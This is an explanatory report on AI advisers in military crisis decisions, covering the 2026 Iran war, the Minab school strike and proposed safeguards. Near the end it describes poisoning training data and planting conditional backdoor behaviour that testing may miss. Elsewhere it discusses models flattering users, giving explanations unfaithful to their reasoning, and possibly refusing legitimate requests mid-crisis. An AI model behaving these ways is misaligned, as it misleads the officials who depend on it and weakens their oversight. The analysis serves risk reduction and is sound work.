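Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, argues in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* that software can confirm commanders' beliefs in a less obvious way, because planners build their assumptions into it, for example that an enemy will behave as it did before. The system may still generate scenarios that contradict those assumptions, but it gives them low confidence scores and puts them in an annex that no commander reads. Commanders accept the rest because it matches what they already think, and their acceptance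 makes the assumptions look sounder.

This is plausible, but human staffs also hide inconvenient scenarios, and a leader can at least ask an AI model for the strongest case against a plan. Neither Schneider nor Srivatsan documents a case in which a model's flattery led a leader into war.

### Less time to decide

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Cooper wanted leaders to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

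Faster analysis could contribute to a miscalculation if an army uses the time it saves to act sooner instead of giving leaders longer to think. If missiles will arrive in 20 minutes, software that cuts the assessment of the warning from 12 minutes to 2 gives a president 18 minutes to decide instead of 8. But if one side uses those extra 10 minutes to act sooner, its enemy may feel pressure to do the same. When each side expects the other to act within minutes, waiting for a second source to confirm a warning starts to look reckless, even though it is the best protection against a false alarm.

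Srivatsan argues that speed had already made human review a formality in the 2026 Iran war, because AI systems suggested about 42 targets an hour (1,000 in 24 hours). That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers could review targets at the same time and may have approved some before the war.

The danger also arises mostly when a leader is responding to an attack. A leader considering an invasion usually has months to think, as Putin did.

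### False data

An AI adviser given false data may draw a false conclusion with great confidence. In 2014, US Central Command expected Iraqi forces to hold the city of Mosul against a few thousand fighters from the Islamic State group. The Iraqi army's numbers included "ghost soldiers", who did not turn up but still received half their pay, and Mosul fell. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that AI would not have prevented this. That may be too pessimistic, because software could have compared the payroll with other data, such as the amount of food each unit ate, if someone had collected it.

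An enemy can also plant false data. Rhombus Power says it predicted the invasion of Ukraine partly from purchases near Russian bases. A government that knew about this method could tell its soldiers to shop normally before a real attack, or to stock up when it wanted to fake one.

Engineers cannot fully test an adviser against such tricks in peacetime. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s to Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence. Parnas argued that the software needed assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it.

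### Two systems watching each other

If two rivals both rely on AI, each system's output becomes part of the other's input. Suppose each country keeps its forces at alert level 1 in normal times, and adds 80 per cent of the alert level it sees on the other side. Both settle at level 5. Now suppose each country's software overstates the other's alert level by a fifth. Each country then adds 96 per cent of the other's true level, and both settle at 25. If the software overstated it by a quarter or more, the levels would keep rising without limit.

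The same calculation applies to human analysts, and software that slightly understated the other side's alert level would calm the situation. A good adviser might also point out that the rival was only reacting. There is therefore little evidence that AI systems would do worse than people. The models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises often misread one another, but Payne did not compare them with human players. Nobody has publicly documented a real crisis in which two AI systems misread each other.

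### Expecting an easy victory

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, argues that wars often begin when an aggressor thinks a new technology will bring a quick victory. Germany's railways and weapons industry made it overconfident in 1914. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 it hoped precision weapons would make the Iraq war easy. O'Hanlon worries that AI could create similar overconfidence, for example by seeming to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leadership at once.

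His examples are all wars that happened. A stronger test would also count the times when a country acquired an impressive new technology and did not attack anyone. Some of his cases also have other explanations, such as Germany's fear of Russia's growing army.

In Schneider's wargames about cyberweapons, players faced a possible nuclear war with no obvious way to calm the crisis or win. Some received a new cyberweapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, with a warning that its effects were uncertain. They tended to ignore the warning and rely on the weapon. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were more likely to use it and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Because the games tested cyberweapons, they only suggest how leaders might treat AI.

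In the bargaining model, such confidence on both sides can prevent a deal. Suppose two evenly matched governments each believe that their own AI adds 20 percentage points to their chance of winning. The attacker puts its chance at 70 per cent, and the defender puts the attacker's chance at 30. Their estimates are 40 points apart, too far for a deal at the costs of war assumed earlier. This can happen even if the AI advises no one. An accurate AI adviser could help by showing both governments that their AI added less to their chances than they thought.

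### Would a machine have been more cautious in the Cold War?

In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, O'Hanlon describes three crises in which people showed more restraint than the doctrine of the time suggested:

- In October 1962, almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a private deal.
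- In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation.
- In November 1983, NATO practised a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer, using dummy warheads. Soviet forces responded by preparing real ones. Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised against responding in kind.

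O'Hanlon thinks an AI system trained on the ideas of the time might have chosen war in all three cases. This conclusion depends almost entirely on his assumptions about the system. One that had learned only that the United States must keep Soviet weapons out of the Western Hemisphere would probably have recommended strikes on Cuba, as most of Kennedy's advisers did.

A different machine could have copied Petrov's reasoning. Suppose an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real. If only 1 per cent of real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of false alarms would show that few, then an alarm showing five missiles has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being real. A program could have made this calculation instantly, but only if its designers had considered beforehand whether a real attack would begin with so few missiles, a question Petrov thought of during the alarm.

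These crises are also a biased sample, because they all ended without a nuclear war. If an officer had started one by mistake in 1983, people would now cite that mistake as a reason to trust machines. O'Hanlon accepts that a very good AI system might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people. Testing a current model on the same crises wouldn't settle the question, because its training data almost certainly includes how they ended. O'Hanlon's examples are a better argument against letting a machine decide than against letting it advise. Petrov, for example, could overrule the warning system in 1983 because it only informed him.

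### Which armies use AI decision support?

The United States has published the most about its military use of AI. CSET says the American military has adopted systems such as Maven at its combatant command headquarters around the world. Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven. Google was an early partner but withdrew the following year, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Palantir, an American software company, now develops Maven.

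Kahn and colleagues describe systems in other countries. Israel used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports suggested that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's recommendations, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Ukraine's Delta and similar systems combine battlefield reports and recommend actions.

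There is much less public evidence about China. Kahn and colleagues say that China, like the United States and Russia, is experimenting with decision-support software in its command structure to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. They do not describe a particular Chinese system or say how officers use one. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its commanders have had little chance to show how far they would trust such software in combat. American planners could therefore badly misjudge how Chinese forces would use AI in a crisis over Taiwan.

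### What did AI do in the Iran war?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days. The evidence for claims about AI's part in the war varies widely.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
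| AI sorted data and helped plan strikes | Named American officials |
| Claude helped suggest targets | Press reports that disagree about its role |
| Staff relied too much on Maven before the strike on a school in Minab | Press reports of an unpublished investigation |
| AI caused leaders to underestimate Iran | Inference from how the war went |

At a Palantir conference in March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it then identified the American unit best placed to hit a target and proposed how to attack, including which weapons to use. A Central Command spokesman said AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, according to Jewish World Review's *War games*.

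Reports differ on the role of Claude, which became part of Maven in late 2024. The Washington Post, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Both descriptions could be true if Claude finds points of interest and people or other software turn them into targets. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a senior Pentagon official said that the military also used xAI's Grok in the strikes on Iran.

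Someone linked to Iran also tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026).

All these uses concern how to fight. None of the officials said that Trump or his advisers used AI to predict how Iran would respond or to decide whether to attack.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base. In March, American officials blamed the strike on human error and outdated information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people reviewing the target with old information could easily have mistaken the school for a military site.

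In September, American media reported more of what Pentagon investigators had found. According to a CCTV report on the Chinese site ifeng (2026), satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026) attributes these findings to Bloomberg.

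If the reports are right, Minab involved a kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not test. The staff were misled by the absence of a warning rather than by a wrong one. They took it as a sign that the data were sound, although Maven had no access to the analyst's note. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, who says such tragedies often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis adds that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing military tasks. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

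Minab was a targeting error, but a similar failure could occur in a decision to go to war if a president assumed that an adviser would have mentioned any serious problem with a plan.

### Did AI mislead American leaders about Iran?

The war has not gone as its planners seem to have hoped. O'Connor reports that nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. Iran's supreme leader died on the first day, and his son replaced him. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly run out of designated targets.

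The AI researcher Gary Marcus argues that AI was good for operations but not for strategy in the Iran war (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). He paraphrases a diplomat from a country outside the war, who said that the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience and overestimated the chance of regime change. Marcus says AI might have contributed to these misjudgments because language models lack a deep understanding of the world, struggle with situations unlike their training data, and flatter their users.

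Marcus calls this a "hot take", and it depends on the diplomat's remark that the United States "presumably" used AI in its strategy. There is good evidence that AI helped with operations and that leaders misjudged Iran, but neither shows that AI caused the misjudgment. Srivatsan goes further, writing that AI systems gave low probabilities to the closure of the strait and buried the scenario in annexes. He cites no planning document that shows this, and the table that sets out the process is his own.

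At least three explanations fit what happened. Leaders may have received AI forecasts that Iran would give in quickly, which is possible because several of the public models that Li and colleagues tested did predict quick containment at first. Leaders may instead have used AI only to choose targets and never asked for such a forecast. Or they may have received a pessimistic AI forecast and ignored it. One reader commented on Marcus's article that DeepSeek, when asked just before the war, had put the chance of installing an acceptable government at "basically zero". If this anecdote is accurate, a pessimistic forecast was available from a free chatbot.

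Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, gives O'Connor an explanation that doesn't depend on bad advice. He says the systems were designed to produce as many valuable targets as possible and did not assess whether more strikes would bring victory, and that leaders then mistook speed and scale for success. This resembles O'Hanlon's warning about technology and easy victories, but Feldstein is describing how leaders judged the war, and their confidence may have come from the early strikes rather than from earlier beliefs. Records of officials' questions to their software before 28 February and its answers would help decide between these explanations, but none are public.

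## What safeguards would make AI advice less dangerous in a crisis?

AI advice can reduce error in a crisis only if the system works in that situation and its users notice when it doesn't. The rival's system matters too, because a good American system cannot correct a false alarm from a Chinese one. Most published recommendations concern the users. Probasco and colleagues, most of them at Georgetown University, note that all five of their recommendations are about people rather than technology, because they expect some software flaws to remain.

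### Limiting what the system does

CSET wants commanders to decide in advance when, where and for what purpose their staff may use a decision-support system, and to adjust those rules as conditions change. For example, a general watching a neighbouring country's army gather might let the system summarise reports and flag unusual movements, but not forecast whether that country will attack.

One reason for such limits is that a test shows little about tasks it did not include. Some early products based on language models resembled an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose a plan and send commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues worry that people would use such a product for tasks on which nobody had tested it.

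Conditions can also change after the tests. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A war can change behaviour at least as much, so an AI system with an excellent peacetime record might fail in the first week of a crisis, when leaders most want its help.

How a system words its output also matters. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version prompts the user to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. If there were only ten cases, nine of which led to unrest, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

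### Preparing the people who use it

CSET recommends that operators study a system's limits and practise with it, and that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination. Units would need regular certification because the software and its surroundings keep changing. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, similar to existing weapons safety officers, to record the system's failures and its users' mistakes.

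These measures suit a command centre better than a president's office, because a president is unlikely to take an examination. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* makes the more realistic proposal of involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A president could spend an afternoon on a simulated crisis in which the organisers had planted errors in some of the system's answers. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. Planted errors would be especially useful with very accurate software, because people tend to check it less.

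Asking an AI system to explain its advice is a weaker check than it seems. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that language models can give explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer, and that these explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep readable records of a model's reasoning. These records would help investigators after a mistake only if they accurately showed how the model reached its answer.

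### A procedure for asking an AI adviser

Suppose a president has to decide whether to strike first because a neighbour may be about to attack. A safer procedure might go like this:

1. Before anyone consults the AI system, each human adviser writes down the chance of an attack, the chance of winning a war and the likely losses.
2. The system answers the same questions. They are precise enough to check later, such as whether foreign troops will cross the border by 30 June.
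3. A second model, from another developer, gets the job of attacking the proposed plan. Nobody tells it which plan the president prefers.
4. Staff trace the evidence behind each main conclusion and count how many separate sources it has.
5. The president sees the human and machine estimates side by side and asks what explains the largest differences.
6. An office that does not report to the planners stores every forecast and scores it once the outcome is known.

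The order of the first two steps is important. Suppose a general thinks the chance of an attack is 30 per cent and the system's estimate is 70. If the general sees the system's figure first, he may say 60, and the president will hear something close to agreement instead of a serious dispute. Combining separate estimates also improves accuracy. If the general and the system are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by about 14, compared with 20 if the general copies the system.

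Assigning a model to attack the plan makes sycophancy less of a problem, because the user has asked for criticism. But such a model will find fault with good plans too, so the president learns little from the mere fact that it objects. Its objections are useful when staff can check them. For example, if a model had objected to Russia's 2022 plan on the grounds that the convoys lacked the fuel for a long fight, an officer could have compared the fuel loads with the distances.

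Scoring the forecasts would gradually show how far to trust the adviser. Suppose one adviser's "80 per cent" forecasts come true 80 per cent of the time, and another's only 60 per cent. About 36 forecasts would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No government faces 36 decisions about war, but an adviser could make that many forecasts in a month about troop movements, votes and border incidents. A good record on these would be encouraging, though it would not prove that the adviser could predict how a war would go.

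### What "a human decides" requires

A rule that a human must decide is a weak safeguard on its own, because an officer can comply by approving each AI recommendation within seconds. An officer is better able to catch bad recommendations with enough time, separate evidence and the authority to refuse.

| | Officer who approves in seconds | Officer who can really review |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations stopped | 5 | 80 |
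| Bad recommendations that go ahead | 95 | 20 |
| Good recommendations refused | 0 | 45 |

A human made every decision in both columns. Real review also leads the second officer to turn down 45 good recommendations, some of which could have been warnings of a real attack.

The second officer needs all three advantages. An officer with an hour to spare but only the system's own data would probably miss most errors that came from the data, as staff seem to have done before the strike on the school in Minab. An officer who had better evidence but expected punishment for causing a delay might approve the recommendation anyway.

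An army can also weaken human review without changing the software. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israeli officers closely supervised the Lavender and Gospel targeting systems before October 2023, but that the policy then changed. "We didn't go through them one by one," one source said of the targets. Even if early reports exaggerated how hasty the reviews became, supervision could still have decreased.

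Whether an army has time to review targets carefully is partly a choice about staffing, although armies often say they lack the time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. The Maven team that did the work of 2,000 people was roughly that size, so the army could double the team to add these reviewers and still save nearly all the labour.

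When a president has 20 minutes before missiles arrive, the best protection is a nuclear force that would survive the attack, because the president could then wait to see whether the warning was real. Hiring reviewers would not give the president more time.

### The American and Chinese rules

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

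In June 2026, a Senate committee proposed safeguards in its draft of the annual defence bill. Human operators would have to be able to supervise an AI system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work against enemies who adapt, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

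Unlike the directive, the draft touches on advice. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but does not specify what that judgment would involve. An officer who approved an AI-written plan after a glance might therefore still comply.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover advice? |
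|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force since January 2023; Trump ordered an update in June 2026 | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | Policy statement from 2022 | Yes, for informing a president's decision on nuclear use |
| Senate draft | Not law when the committee approved it | Partly, for planning attacks |
| China's position paper | Recommendations from 2021 | No, only weapon systems |

The White House has been moving in the other direction. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear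 whether the Pentagon met it.

In its 2021 paper, China asks for human control of weapon systems, but it does not seem to have published a military rule as detailed as the American directive. Probasco and colleagues report that China's armed forces have asked developers for decision-making software for battalion and company commanders, and that a Chinese company, StarSee, offers a system to guide commanders with real-time intelligence. This is consistent with China's position, because software that only advises leaves a person in control of the weapon.

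### May a supplier restrict military use?

Companies that make AI models can set their own limits where government rules leave gaps. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. It threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke a law that would force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory because they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

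Hegseth ordered the designation on 27 February, the day before the Iran war began. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts have since disagreed:

- On 27 August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under another law. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, summarises her ruling: the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.
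- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the original designation by two votes to one.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

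The government's best argument is about reliability. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority in Washington worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The concern is reasonable because Anthropic's limits were in the model's own safeguards as well as in the contract, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Commanders can read a contract's limits in advance, but a model might misread a legitimate request and refuse it during a crisis. Anthropic says it has never tried to restrict particular operations.

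Another argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. AFPI, a think tank close to Trump, says a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". This is less persuasive while Congress has not decided what is lawful. A company that declines a contract also vetoes nothing if the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard because other suppliers are available. Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned advice, so even if Anthropic wins in court, a president could still ask Claude whether to start a war. Amodei's statement lists simulation and operational planning among Claude's existing uses.

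Trump's June memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). This would keep a commander from suddenly losing a tool during a crisis. But a company that discovered a dangerous flaw would still need a fast way to warn the military, and the military would need a procedure for switching the model off itself.

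### What could rivals share?

Each government gains if the other's warning system works, just as the United States gained when the Soviet Union locked its nuclear weapons. Bessent has named methods for testing models as a subject for the US–China dialogue, and the two governments could extend this to military advice. Academics would write several hundred files of reports about invented countries, half describing an exercise and half describing preparations for an attack. Each government would test its own systems on these files at home and keep the results secret.

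The United States and China could also hold joint crisis exercises, perhaps starting with retired officers. American and Chinese teams would lead two fictional states, each with an AI adviser, and the organisers would give one side a false alarm. The exercise would show how quickly the teams contacted each other and whether an explanation from the other side changed the adviser's estimate. Since both teams would know their rival was watching, they might behave more calmly than in a real crisis.

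Sharing data on AI incidents would be the easiest safeguard to start, because one country can begin alone. Probasco and colleagues suggest that armies publish at least some reports of AI failures. Other armies could then avoid the same mistakes, and rivals might communicate more clearly when a malfunction looked like aggression. Governments would probably leave out their most embarrassing failures, though.

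These measures do not require states to reveal their real war plans or the evidence that would trigger an attack, which no state would do. Shared test cases could still give something away. If American experts insisted that a certain movement of fuel trucks meant an attack, China would learn what to hide. Historical cases would reveal less, but the models have already been trained on accounts of how those ended.

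CSET also proposes restraint in attacking AI systems. It warns that a government that found one of its AI systems had been compromised might doubt its other capabilities and escalate deliberately if war seemed close. A promise not to tamper with each other's warning systems would therefore benefit both sides, but it would be hard to verify, because an intruder who only wants to read a system's data may look the same as one who wants to corrupt it.

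If both governments consulted one trusted model to bring their estimates closer together, both would have a strong reason to corrupt it, and so would any third country that wanted a war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how an attacker could feed false examples into the training data or plant behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Testing might not reveal the planted behaviour. If the conditions occurred in one of every ten million possible cases, a million random tests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding them.

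A shared model could also mislead both governments at once, even if nobody had tampered with it. Two separate models that passed the same tests would agree less often, but a government that received a false alarm would be more likely to hear from its rival that something was wrong.
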